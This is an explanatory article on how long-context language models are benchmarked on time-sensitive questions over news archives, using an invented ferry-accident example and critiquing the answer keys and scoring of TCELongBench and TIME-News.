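# Long-context language models and time-sensitive questions over news archives: what the benchmarks test and what they miss

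## Dates in a news archive and how a question about them is scored

A news archive is a collection of news articles, each with a publication date. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in hundreds of these articles at once and answer questions about them. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many of the questions are time-sensitive, meaning the right answer depends on the time the question refers to or when it is asked. Benchmarks that ask such questions with very long prompts date from 2024, when TCELongBench put a month of coverage of one story into a single prompt.

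News is harder to work with than it looks because articles about the same event overlap, refer to earlier events and correct one another. Five short articles about an invented ferry accident show most of these problems.

### Five articles about one ferry

| Article | Publication date | Contents | Event date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tue 4 March 2025 | The ferry Annick sank off Skerrow last night. Nine people died. | 3 March 2025 |
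| B | Fri 7 March 2025 | Divers recovered four more bodies yesterday. The official toll is now 13. | 6 March 2025 |
| C | Mon 10 March 2025 | Correction: the coast guard this morning cut the official toll from 13 to 12. It had counted one victim twice. | 10 March 2025 |
| D | Wed 12 March 2025 | The ferry company's director resigned a week ago, the company has confirmed. | 5 March 2025 |
| E | Tue 3 March 2026 | A year ago today the Annick sank with the loss of 13 lives. | 3 March 2025 |

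An article's publication date is the day it appeared, and its event date is the day the reported event took place. The two dates match only for article C. Articles A and B appeared a day after the event, D a week after, and E a year after. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, gives the example of a 2013 article on the 2010 Academy Awards.

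Sorting this archive by publication date puts the resignation after the divers' find and the correction, although it came before both. To date it correctly, a reader has to notice the words "a week ago" and subtract a week from 12 March. Article E allows a simpler mistake, which is to take the date at the top for the date of the event and conclude that a ferry sank in 2026.

The question date is the day from which somebody asks, and it determines what words such as "current" and "last year" refer to. If the question is about the current official death toll, the correct answer is nine on 5 March 2025, 13 on 8 March and 12 on 15 March. Nine and 13 are superseded facts, meaning that each was the official figure when the article appeared but was later replaced by a newer one. Articles C, D and E had not been published by 8 March, so a benchmark that includes them for a question with that date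 shows the model information that was not yet available. Whoever writes the question therefore also has to decide where the archive stops.

How much the question date matters varies a great deal. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. For 1,121 of them the speed itself depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change by the hour during the Games and not at all between them, and a death toll is much the same, restless for a week and then fixed. (The classes are rough. Language models supplied the labels, which matched the judgement of graduate students on 76% of a 240-question sample.)

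### Six questions to put to the archive

- Locate a fact: how many bodies did divers recover on 6 March 2025? Four.
- Order events: put the divers' find, the director's resignation and the sinking in order. The sinking, the resignation, the find.
- Give a date: on what day did the director resign? 5 March 2025.
- Compute a duration: how many days after the sinking did the director resign? Two.
- State what is current: what is the official death toll? 13 if the question date is 8 March 2025, 12 if it is 15 March.
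- Ask for something that is not there: who replaced the director? No article has the name, and the right response is to say so.

To answer the duration question, a model must date two events and subtract one date from the other, so a wrong answer can help identify the dating mistake. A model that answers "nine days" has almost certainly used article D's publication date, 12 March, as the day of the resignation.

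Dating events and putting them in order may be separate skills. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, from March 2025, tested models on pairs of events from Wikipedia's year pages, asking whether one came before the other. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 scored about 50%, no better than chance, although models in the same study were fairly good at naming the year of an event. Those models are old now, but the result is still a reason to ask both kinds of question.

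### What fits into a prompt, and what a model can find there

A language model reads text as tokens, and as a rule of thumb a token is about three quarters of an English word. According to AI Toolbox, a website with guides to AI products, a million tokens is about 555,000 words for recent Claude models because they cut text into smaller pieces. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the windows of many leading models at roughly 256,000 tokens or more, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2.

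At 600 words an article, a million-token context window holds about 1,250 articles. That is enough for the ferry archive but not for a large newspaper's. The New York Times collection that researchers often use has 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, which at the same length would fill more than 1,400 such windows. Systems for archives of that size therefore use retrieval, a search step that picks a few articles or passages to show the model in place of the whole archive. Piryani and colleagues write in their survey that retrieval is often the main bottleneck for questions about time, and one cause they list is a mismatch between the date of a document and the date of the event in it. In the ferry archive, for example, a search for articles from 5 March, the day the director resigned, returns nothing.

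The model also has a date of its own, its knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the Annick had been a real ferry, that model might well have been able to state the death toll without being given any articles. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions, or the news behind them, are in a model's training data. The same survey warns that many datasets about time come from Wikipedia or news archives that training data probably includes.

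A million-token window does not mean that a model can find things in a million tokens. For each token it produces, a model spreads a fixed amount of attention over the prompt, and this weighting determines how much each earlier token affects the output. Simplified, the share that reaches the evidence is

share = w / (w + the weights of everything else)

where every weight is *e* raised to the power of a matching score. Take evidence with a weight of 100 and 10,000 irrelevant tokens with a weight of 0.001 each. The irrelevant tokens add up to 10, so the evidence keeps 100/110, or 91%. Now add one rival sentence that matches the question equally well. The share drops to 100/210, about 48%. Length costs little here, and resemblance costs a lot.

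*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that, in five small open models, similar sentences elsewhere in the prompt lowered accuracy more than length alone did. Each prompt contained one sentence assigning a secret code to a common noun, such as "river", and ended by asking for that code. One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept an accuracy of 0.96 or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral padding. When padding of the same length consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21, mostly because of sentences that gave the same noun a second code.

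Liu describes nothing in the text that marks either of the two river codes as the right one, so an attentive human would have had to guess too, and part of the lost accuracy comes from asking a question with no settled answer. In a news archive, the dates help settle such conflicts. The ferry archive gives the toll as 9, 13, 12 and 13 again, and a model has to use the dates and the word "correction" to choose among them.

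Liu's models are tiny by current standards, but large models also do worse on long inputs. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. On a retrieval task with eight linked passages scattered through the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.96 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.67 over the full range. Its average between 128,000 and a million tokens was therefore about 45, although all of those lengths are within the window Google advertises. The position of the evidence also matters, even in short prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, where *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

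Later models do better, but their scores still fall as the input gets longer. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a long list, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at those lengths.

### Four ways to run the same test

A single score cannot separate memory from search or search from reasoning. Running the same questions under several conditions goes some way towards it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times over, and suppose it gets these scores (all invented):

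| What the model sees besides the question | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No articles | 30 |
| Retrieved articles | 60 |
| The whole archive | 70 |
| Only the evidence articles | 85 |

The evidence articles are the ones that contain what the question needs. For the date of the resignation that is article D alone.

The no-article score of 30 reflects memory or guessing, and which is more likely depends on the question format. With open questions it is mostly memory, because a model is unlikely to guess a date like "5 March 2025". With four answer options it is mostly guessing, since a model that knows 7 answers in 100 and picks at random for the other 93 would also score about 30.

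The model scored 15 points lower with the whole archive than with only the evidence articles, which suggests that it had trouble finding the relevant pages in the long prompt. It scored 25 points lower with retrieved articles than with the evidence articles, which suggests that the search step fetched the wrong ones. The model also missed 15 questions when given only the evidence articles, and those misses may come from faulty reasoning or errors in the answer key.

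Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman made a similar split in their 2025 paper *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, using US presidents instead of articles. In one version, the model had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia from a shuffled list of 43 and then order them. In the other, it received the right names and only had to order them. GPT-4.1 never picked the right set in 100 attempts, so the first version did not fairly test its ordering. GPT-5 with more reasoning effort did both versions perfectly.

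The split is only approximate, partly because a model still draws on its memory when it is given the articles. In the ferry archive, some of the 85 right answers would have been right without the articles. A model can also repeat a remembered figure that the articles show is out of date.

Choosing the evidence articles also takes reasoning, and in the evidence condition that choice is already made. A model asked for the current death toll is given the answer if it receives only article C, but if it receives B and C it still has to work out which figure replaced the other. The score gap between the whole archive and the evidence articles therefore partly reflects reasoning, and how much depends on which articles count as evidence.

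A faulty answer key can penalize a model for finding the right answer. Suppose the question writer took a final toll of 13 from article E, but the archive also contains a correction to 12. A model given only article E answers 13 and is marked correct. The same model given the whole archive finds the correction, answers 12 and is marked wrong, which looks like a failure of search. The remedy is for people to reread the articles. Checkers for the benchmark *TIME* (2025) had to judge whether the text could answer each question, whether the standard answer was correct and, for ordering questions, whether the order was correct.

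Small gaps between scores may also be noise. With 100 questions, a score of 70 has a margin of about nine points either way, so the 10-point gap between retrieved articles and the whole archive proves little by itself. Counting the questions a model got right with the evidence and wrong without it is more useful than subtracting totals.

### Scoring an order

Scoring most of the six kinds of question only requires checking one answer against the key, but an answer to an ordering question can be partly right.

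The exact-order score is the share of ordering questions in which the model puts every event in its right place. Since n events can be arranged in n! ways (1 × 2 × … × n), a random guess is right with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 6 for three events, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. If the question offers four orders to choose from, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, however many events there are.

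Pairwise accuracy is more lenient than scoring the whole order as right or wrong. It is the share of all n(n−1)/2 pairs of events in which the earlier event is placed first. Random guessing scores one half on average. Some contests report both measures, including ClinicalSkillQA, a 2026 shared task on putting the frames of a clinical procedure in order. In that task, an order with a missing or repeated frame also counts as wrong.

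In the ordering question from the ferry archive, the correct order is sinking, resignation, divers' find. A model that answers sinking, divers' find, resignation scores 0 for exact order. Its pairwise accuracy is 2/3, because it correctly puts the sinking before both the resignation and the find, and reverses only those two.

That 2/3 is weak evidence of skill, because three of the six possible orders of three events score 2/3 or better, so a blind guesser does at least this well half the time. An average of 2/3 over several hundred questions would be real evidence that the model does better than guessing, though perhaps not that it used the text of the articles. Sorting the articles by publication date, which takes a few lines of code and no language model, gives the same wrong answer as above. It would often give the exact order too, since much news appears within a day or so of the event.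 For news, this sort is a fairer baseline than random guessing, at least where the model can see the publication dates.

The gap between the two scores also widens as lists grow. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman gave GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of twentieth-century events, each of which it had already dated correctly. Its exact-order score was 1.00 for two events, 0.45 for five and 0.10 for ten. Kendall's tau, which equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, was 0.88 for both five and ten events, so 94% of pairs were right at both lengths. The exact-order score can fall like this without the model getting worse at ordering pairs, because five events make 10 pairs and ten events make 45. If each pair had an independent 94% chance of being right, all of them would be right 54% of the time for five events and 6% of the time for ten. Pairs are not really independent and there were only 20 lists of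 each length, but these figures are close to the observed scores.

A model can get a low exact-order score on a long list even when its timeline is nearly right. A better model can also avoid the low score. GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered lists of up to 43 presidents perfectly every time. But the order of the presidents is among the best-known sequences in American history, and GPT-5 was working from memory, with no articles to search and no publication dates that could mislead it.

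## TCELongBench: a month of coverage of one story in a single prompt

In *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) collected news stories that ran for between five days and a month, and asked language models what had happened in them, in what order, and what would happen next. Their benchmark, TCELongBench, is named after the "temporal complex event", their term for a story that many articles tell over time; the first four ferry articles would be a very small example.

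The models tested on TCELongBench date from 2023, and no scores for later models seem to have been published, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. One result is still interesting, because a simple sort by date, with no language model reading the articles, put events in order better than the models did. This is partly because of the models and partly because of how the answer key was made, so the steps in making it are worth going through.

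### From articles to questions

The articles come from GDELT, a project that monitors news media around the world. An earlier dataset had already grouped its Middle East coverage into stories by clustering similar articles published close together in time. Zhang and colleagues removed the stories that were too short or too long, which left 2,289. On average, a story lasts 17 days and has 29 articles and 18,589 tokens. The most common length is only around 10,000 tokens, because some very long stories raise the average.

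A small language model, XGen-7B, summarised each article and then condensed each day's summaries into one. GPT-3.5 split the daily summaries into key points, each a single sentence that makes sense on its own and is dated to the day it came from. Software then removed some stray text and any key point that closely matched an earlier one, which cut the list from 137,041 to 91,574.

The date on a key point is the article's publication date, and no step in the process works out when the event happened. GPT-3.5 is instructed to leave out events more than a month old, which still allows many that are days or weeks old.

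The key points became three sets of questions:

- Detail (61,053 questions). GPT-3.5 wrote a question and a short answer about one key point, then added three wrong options. One is a misreading of the same article, one comes from an article of a different day, and one is invented. The option from the other day may even be true, as long as it doesn't answer the question.
- Order (21,164 questions). Software looked for key points that mention the same person, place or organisation and took three with neighbouring dates. The model has to put the shuffled sentences in order.
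- Forecast (6,604 questions). GPT-3.5 wrote a question about the last day of the story. The models see the articles up to the day before and either pick one of four options or answer in their own words.

GPT-3.5 also did most of the checking. It had to approve each question in "more than two" of three rounds, which literally means all three. Zhang and colleagues scored the models only on the test set, which has 344 stories and 8,801 detail, 2,967 order and 1,012 forecast questions.

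### The Golan Heights example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate all three tasks with one of the stories, which covers reactions to President Trump's recognition of the Golan Heights as Israeli territory in March 2019. Israel captured the plateau from Syria in 1967.

The detail question is how Syria responded. The options are that it requested UN money for rebuilding, declared victory over the Islamic State group, considered military action against Israel, or requested an urgent meeting of the UN Security Council. The last is correct, according to an article dated 28 March. A model has to find that one report among several weeks of coverage to be sure of the answer, but someone familiar with diplomacy could well guess it without reading anything.

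The order question has three sentences, with these dates in the answer key:

| Event to put in order | Date in the answer key |
|---|---|
| Syria requests an urgent Security Council meeting | 28 March 2019 |
| US maps will show the Golan Heights as part of Israel | 29 March 2019 |
| Lebanon states that the Shebaa Farms, a strip of land it claims, are not part of the Golan Heights | 31 March 2019 |

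The forecast question asks how the international community will respond after 17 April, and the correct option is that it will condemn Israel's position. A model only has to assume that the reactions in the earlier articles will continue. France, Germany, Britain, Russia and others had condemned the American decision by 29 March, and the European Union rejected it on 16 April. GPT-3.5's training data also runs to 2021, two years after the April 2019 event it is asked to predict.

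### Detail questions: memory, search and reading

Models with a window of 4,096 tokens answered each question twice, first without any articles and then with three retrieved 512-token passages, about 8% of an average story. Zhang and colleagues tried retrieving passages by matching words, by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and by a hybrid of the two with an extra ranking step. Models with longer windows got all the articles with their dates. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the GPT models, for random guessing, and for three postgraduate students who answered a small sample.

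| Who answered | What they saw | Detail | Order | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25 | 16.7 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | No articles | 56.5 | 16.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | Passages from the hybrid search | 84.0 | 18.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), 16,000-token window | The story | 82.4 | 19.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), 128,000-token window | The story | 91.9 | 29.6 | 72.0 |
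| Three students, 84 questions | The story | 85.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 |

The GPT-4 figure for detail comes from a random 1,000 questions, because running all of them cost too much.

GPT-3.5 got more than half of the detail questions right without seeing any articles. A model that knew 42% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memory, since they did not check whether the articles were in the models' training data. Memory probably explains most of it. The students judged that a reader needs the articles for 96% of the detail questions, and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 26.3% without them and spread its choices almost evenly over the four options. But Vicuna-7B also has less general knowledge for ruling out implausible options, and GPT-3.5 may have had an easier time with answers written by another version of GPT-3.5. There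 is no score without the articles for GPT-4, which had more chance to remember the news, so it is unclear how much of its 91.9% came from reading them.

There is also no score for models given only the evidence articles, but the search results allow a rough estimate. The hybrid search returned a passage from the evidence article for 75.3% of the detail questions, and a passage from the right day for 87.5%. If GPT-3.5 was right 56.5% of the time when the search missed, the same as its score without articles, it must have answered 88% to 93% of the other questions correctly to reach 84.0% overall. The range depends on which search figure counts as a hit. The same calculation for the open model Llama-2-13B, which scored 35.2% without articles and 79.8% with passages, gives 86% to 94%. On this estimate, the two models read the passages about equally well, and most of GPT-3.5's lead came from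 memory.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with a suitable search step can match one with a long window. For GPT-3.5 the scores are nearly level, at 84.0% and 82.4%, but they come from two releases of the model five months apart, so the small gap is no evidence for either method. The open models differ much more. Vicuna-7B scored 68.6% with three passages, while a version with its window extended to 16,000 tokens scored 37.3% with the story in its prompt. LongChat-7B has a nominal window of 32,000 tokens but could use much less text than that, and it scored 26.5%, about what guessing gives. ChatGLM3-6B scored 79.4% with a window of the same size, so a small model could do the task.

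### Ordering, and the sort that beat the models

Without articles, GPT-3.5 scored 16.8% on ordering, practically the same as random guessing. Anything it remembered about these events didn't help it order them when they were only days apart. With the full story, it scored 19.5% and GPT-4 scored 29.6%. A model could match GPT-4's score by working out about 16 orders in every 100 and guessing the rest.

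Some scores are well below guessing. Llama-2-13B went from 18.3% without articles to 10.5% with passages from the word-matching search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unsuitable passages misled the stronger models, but another of their measures points to formatting errors. It counts how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a model's answer into the right one. For three events, every wrong order is exactly two such edits away, so the average number of edits should be twice the share of wrong answers. This holds for GPT-3.5 without articles, which averaged 1.67 edits. Llama-2-13B with passages should average 1.79, but Zhang and colleagues report 2.21. The extra edits probably come from answers that were not a list of three letters, which the scoring treats as wrong. If each of those needed three edits, they made up about 42% of the answers, and Llama-2-13B got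 18% of the others right. On that assumption, it was guessing both with and without passages, but with them it more often failed to give its guess in the required form.

Zhang and colleagues' better search method for ordering events looked up each of the three events separately. From the top three passages for each event, it kept the one with the earliest date, because news articles often repeat earlier reports. The models then received the three chosen passages with their dates.

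The date-sorting rule uses the same three passages but no model, and lists the events from earliest to latest by the date on each passage. Zhang and colleagues write that this beat the other approaches "by a considerable margin". They show the score only in a chart, without a number in the text, but it can be roughly estimated from their search results. For 26.7% of the questions, the three passages found by the hybrid search had exactly the three dates in the answer key, so sorting them should almost always give the right order. If sorting did no better than guessing on the remaining 73.3%, it would get another 12 points, for a total of about 39%. The best score for any model that worked from the same kind of passages was 19.0%, from Vicuna-13B. The estimated 39% would also put sorting ahead of GPT-4, which had the articles of the whole story.

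Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hardly used the dates in their prompts. That seems right for these models. The passages were short and dated, so the models only had to match three sentences to three passages and compare the dates, yet they did barely better than chance.

### An answer key made from publication dates

The comparison still favours sorting by publication date, because the answer key is ordered the same way. For the ferry archive, such a key would put the director's resignation after the divers' find, and a model that used the words "a week ago" to work out the true order would get no credit for it. The prompt calls only for a "chronological storyline", without specifying that events should be ordered by publication date.

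The Golan question has a mild case of this. The article says that Syria asked for the meeting "on Tuesday", but 28 March 2019 was a Thursday, so Syria made its request on the 26th. The order stays the same here, as it usually will when the lag is a day or two, because the events in an ordering question are 5.79 days apart on average. Older events that are reported late cause more serious problems, and so do sentences that don't describe an event at all. For example, one sentence is about a plan for US maps to show the Golan Heights as part of Israel, and 29 March is only the date on which an article mentioned the plan.

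Zhang and colleagues tried to filter out such sentences by asking GPT-3.5 whether each key point described something that had just happened or was happening, and they instructed it to reject people's views and future events. The question they print as their example passed this check, although it contains a plan and a government's opinion about a border.

A second check on the ordering questions is even weaker. It used GPT-3.5 to judge whether three key points, listed in the answer key's order, were in chronological order, without giving it the articles. Every ordering question in the benchmark got a yes. But when the chat version of GPT-3.5 had to produce the order itself, also without the articles, it was right only 16.8% of the time. A model that can't work out the right order is a poor judge of it, and GPT-3.5 probably accepted whatever order it was given.

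The students found that 77.78% of the ordering questions met the "temporal" requirement, meaning that the sentences described events that had just happened or were happening. More than one in five did not, although GPT-3.5 had approved all of them on the same point. The dates are a separate problem. The students could trace the sentences to articles from the right day for 86.67% of the questions. A daily summary leaves out most of what the day's articles contain, so an event can appear in Monday's articles and first reach a summary on Wednesday. The answer key then gives Wednesday, and a model that found Monday's article would be marked wrong.

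All this comes from a small sample. Three students answered 84 of the 88,821 questions, drawn from ten stories. Their average accuracy was 77.38%, which Zhang and colleagues read as a sign that the tasks are hard for people. It could equally mean that some of the answer keys are wrong, and the students' 71.11% accuracy on ordering questions is close to the share of questions that passed the temporal check. The sample had only 30 ordering questions, so the true figure could be about 16 points higher or lower.

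Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score, but they can't explain why GPT-4 got 29.6% on ordering. If about three quarters of the questions are sound, a model that read the dates properly should have scored around 70%, as the students did. The 2023 models scored far below that.

A current model might do well on these questions. GPT-5 already ordered long lists of presidents perfectly from memory, and matching three sentences to dated articles does not look harder. If a 2026 model scored 75%, nobody could tell from the score whether the other 25% were the model's mistakes or errors in the answer key. A score near 100% would be more suspicious, because the model would have to follow publication dates even where an article's text contradicts them.

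### Forecasts that need little news

Articles helped much less on the forecast questions than on the detail questions. With passages from the hybrid search, GPT-3.5's score rose from 54.2% to 61.7% on forecast questions, a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 27.5 points on detail questions. One reason may be that the model had memorized many of the right answers, or that anyone would expect them. The students also found that only 77.78% of the forecast questions had support in the last day's articles and were still open the day before.

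When the models had to answer in their own words, Zhang and colleagues scored them by word overlap with the reference answer, and giving them the articles made almost no difference to the scores. Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness, however. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of answers to 100 questions into correct, wrong and evasive, Llama-2-7B had more correct answers than Vicuna-7B despite its lower overlap score. GPT-3.5 gave evasive answers most often, such as saying that the future is difficult to predict, and Zhang and colleagues suspect its safety training is the cause. Declining to guess can be careful or useless depending on the question, and the scoring doesn't distinguish the two.

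### Length, position and trimmed prompts

To measure the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues sorted the detail questions by the size of the story, in bands of up to 4,000 tokens, 4,000 to 8,000, 8,000 to 12,000 and longer. Accuracy dropped as the stories got longer. But longer stories also have more articles about the same people and places, so the bands don't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar text. In Liu's experiment with secret codes, similar sentences hurt small models more than length alone did.

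TCELongBench tested the effect of position by moving the articles from the evidence date to different places in the prompt for 100 detail questions and running the models again. Most models did better when those articles were near the end, just before the question, but LongChat-7B with a 16,000-token window did not. With so few questions, only large differences are reliable, and moving the articles also breaks the date order of the story.

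An article's position in the story also affects whether the model sees it. The average story doesn't fit into a 16,000-token window, so Zhang and colleagues removed whole articles from the longer stories, but never those from the evidence date. For detail questions, they removed the latest articles first, working backwards, and turned to the start of the story only if that wasn't enough. For ordering questions, they first removed articles after the last event, then articles before the first event, and then a random selection from in between, but kept all articles from the dates of the three events.

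Cutting articles this way requires knowing the answer, since otherwise there is no way to tell which articles to keep. On detail questions, the rule also helps the model by shortening the prompt and moving the evidence towards the end, where most models do best. GPT-3.5 had this help when it scored 82.4% with the long window, but not when it scored 84.0% with retrieval, because the search step had to find the evidence. Retrieval therefore looks slightly better than the raw scores suggest. The model's 19.5% on ordering looks worse, because the cuts had kept the right dates and removed some of the others.

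This problem mostly doesn't affect GPT-4's scores, because its window was almost seven times the length of an average story and few stories can have needed cutting.

### A small prompt by 2026 standards

An average TCELongBench story fills less than 2% of a million-token window, so about 53 would fit into one prompt. The four-million-token window of the model in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) would hold about 215. For the leaderboard of recent models in *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) looked for tasks with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. None of the five they chose comes from TCELongBench.

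So the "long" in the name no longer applies, at least for models with the largest windows. The benchmark remains a test of whether a model can keep track of a few weeks of overlapping reports, and the ordering questions could still be useful for that if somebody replaced the dates in the answer key with event dates. TIME-News builds new questions on the same articles.

Memorization has become a bigger problem since 2024. The example stories come from 2017 and 2019, and the questions have been public for more than two years, so a current model may have seen both. Zhang and colleagues point out that their pipeline would also work on new articles, which would avoid contamination for a while. LiveNewsBench, a later benchmark, regularly replaces its questions for that reason. Questions that the TCELongBench pipeline generated from new articles would still take their dates from the day of publication.

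## TIME-News: ordering and dating events from three retrieved articles

TIME-News takes its stories from the same collection as TCELongBench but asks ten types of question about them instead of three, ranging from the date of a single event to the order of three events. It is part of *TIME*, a benchmark that Shaohang Wei and colleagues at Peking University and Huawei presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and it contains 19,958 of the benchmark's 38,522 questions. The rest are about facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and about long chat conversations.

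The models answered each TIME-News question from three passages picked by a search step, about 1,500 tokens in all, and never from a whole story. They did badly at putting events in order but well on most multiple-choice questions. On one task, the same model scored almost ten times higher on one set of questions than on another.

### Ten kinds of question about one speech

Wei and colleagues chose 600 stories with news on five to ten different dates. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, used TCELongBench's dated key points to write three questions per story for each of nine tasks. The tenth task, ordering three events, uses 3,758 questions from TCELongBench, whose correct answers order the events by publication date.

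The tasks form three levels. The examples below all come from one story, about the speech Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave to the US Congress in March 2015 against the wishes of many Democrats.

| Level | Task | Example, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date an event | When will Netanyahu address Congress? | 3 March 2015 |
| 1 | Compute a duration | How many days passed between the first opposition to the speech on 19 February 2015 and its announcement on 27 February? | 8 days |
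| 1 | Compare two durations | Which took longer: from the rise in tension to the White House's countermeasures, or from its idea of limiting communication with Israel to its work on a response? | The second |
| 1 | Compare two events | Which came first: Democrats' calls to postpone the speech, or the White House's search for ways to counter it? | The calls |
| 2 | Use a stated time | What was the controversy over the speech planned for April 2015 about? | Netanyahu's opposition to the nuclear talks with Iran |
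| 2 | Use a position in a sequence | What did liberal Democrats do first in response? | Sign a letter asking for a delay |
| 2 | Use a relative time | Who reaffirmed their support for Netanyahu on 21 February 2015? | Jeb Bush and Ted Cruz |
| 3 | Find what happened at the same time | What did liberal Democrats formally request at the time of the planned speech? | A delay |
| 3 | Order three events | (1) Democratic leaders voice concern that nobody consulted them. (2) A number of Democrats oppose the speech. (3) Some Democrats criticise Netanyahu for agreeing to it. | 2, 1, 3 |
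| 3 | Reason from a false premise | If no liberal Democrats had signed the letter, who signed it? | There is no answer |

Models write free-form answers when they date an event, compute a duration or order three events. The other tasks are multiple choice. The two comparison tasks have three options, one of which is that there is hardly any difference, and the rest have four.

Several of these examples have faults. The April date for the speech is wrong, because it took place on 3 March. The duration question oddly puts the first opposition eight days before the announcement, probably because both dates are publication dates. It also states both dates, so a model can answer by subtraction without reading an article. The ordering question uses three opinions that Democrats may have held for weeks, so only the articles' dates put them in any order.

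Three annotators checked a random sample of the questions, and Wei and colleagues kept 299 of the news questions as a hand-checked set. Across the whole benchmark, about 89% of the sampled questions matched their reviewed versions. If the rate is similar for news, about 2,200 of the 19,958 news questions have some fault.

### The length of a story

Wei and colleagues decided against giving models the full text because, by their count, a story averages more than 500,000 tokens. That doesn't fit the figures Zhang and colleagues give for the stories they collected:

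| Average per story | TCELongBench, all 2,289 stories | TIME-News, 600 of those stories |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29 | 871 |
| Tokens | 18,589 | 527,418 |
| Tokens per article | about 634 | 605 |
| Days covered | 17 | 406 |

The two counts differ in the number of articles, not in their length, which is about the same in both. Choosing unusually long stories can't explain the difference, because 600 stories with 871 articles each would have about 523,000 articles, while all 2,289 stories in the source have only about 67,000. Either Wei and colleagues counted the same articles many times, or they took articles from a larger collection than the one they describe. One guess is that they kept a copy of the story with every question and counted all the copies. TIME-News has about 33 questions per story, so this would give a total of roughly the reported size.

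The story lengths reported for TIME-News probably reflect a date-calculation error. Zhang and colleagues left out stories longer than a month, yet the longest is reported to cover 8,900 days, or 24 years. Software that stores dates as eight-digit numbers and subtracts them would produce exactly this figure for a 31-day story running from 10 December 2014 to 10 January 2015, since 20150110 − 20141210 = 8,900. The same error would add about 70 days to a story that runs past the end of any other month. If one story in 25 ran over a New Year and about half of the others over a month's end, the average would be about 400 days, close to the reported 406.

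If the source's figure of 18,589 tokens is right, most of these stories would have fitted whole into the prompt of GPT-4o, one of the models tested, as they did for GPT-4 in TCELongBench. Even at 527,418 tokens, the full text would have fitted in the million-token windows of two other models tested, both versions of Qwen2.5 with "1M" in their names. But running them on that much text for thousands of questions would have been expensive.

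Because of this decision, TIME-News has scores only for models given the three retrieved articles. It has none for models given no articles, the whole story, or only the evidence articles, which would help to separate memory, search and reasoning.

### Three passages and a forced answer

The search step cuts the articles into passages of up to 500 words, so a passage is often a whole short article. Wei and colleagues tried the same three kinds of search as TCELongBench, which are search by words, search by meaning, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid here takes five candidates from each of the other searches and ranks them again. The software then sorts the chosen passages by date. The prompt tells the model that it will never refuse to answer, so when the search doesn't find the evidence, the model has to guess.

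Some questions are hard to answer from three passages. Comparing two durations involves four events, so at least one passage has to cover two of them. For the ordering task, the search uses the whole question, which names all three events, as a single query, although Zhang and colleagues had found it better to look up each event separately.

Wei and colleagues ran the smaller open models on the full set and the larger commercial ones only on the hand-checked set. The table gives percentage scores with hybrid search for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024 that they ran on both sets, and for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. Nobody seems to have published TIME-News scores for a 2026 model.

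| Task | Qwen2.5-14B, full set | Qwen2.5-14B, hand-checked | GPT-4o, hand-checked | o3-mini, hand-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date an event | 71.0 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Compute a duration | 79.8 | 8.4 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Compare two durations | 43.6 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Compare two events | 48.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Use a stated time | 84.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Use a position in a sequence | 70.4 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
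| Use a relative time | 81.4 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Find what happened at the same time | 84.1 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Order three events | 26.6 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Reason from a false premise | 58.6 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 36.7 |

No model got more than 30% of the ordering questions right with any of the three search methods. Random guessing gets 16.7%, and GPT-4 got 29.6% on TCELongBench with the whole story in its prompt. Wei and colleagues suggest that a story has many similar events with slightly different dates, and that models pick the wrong ones.

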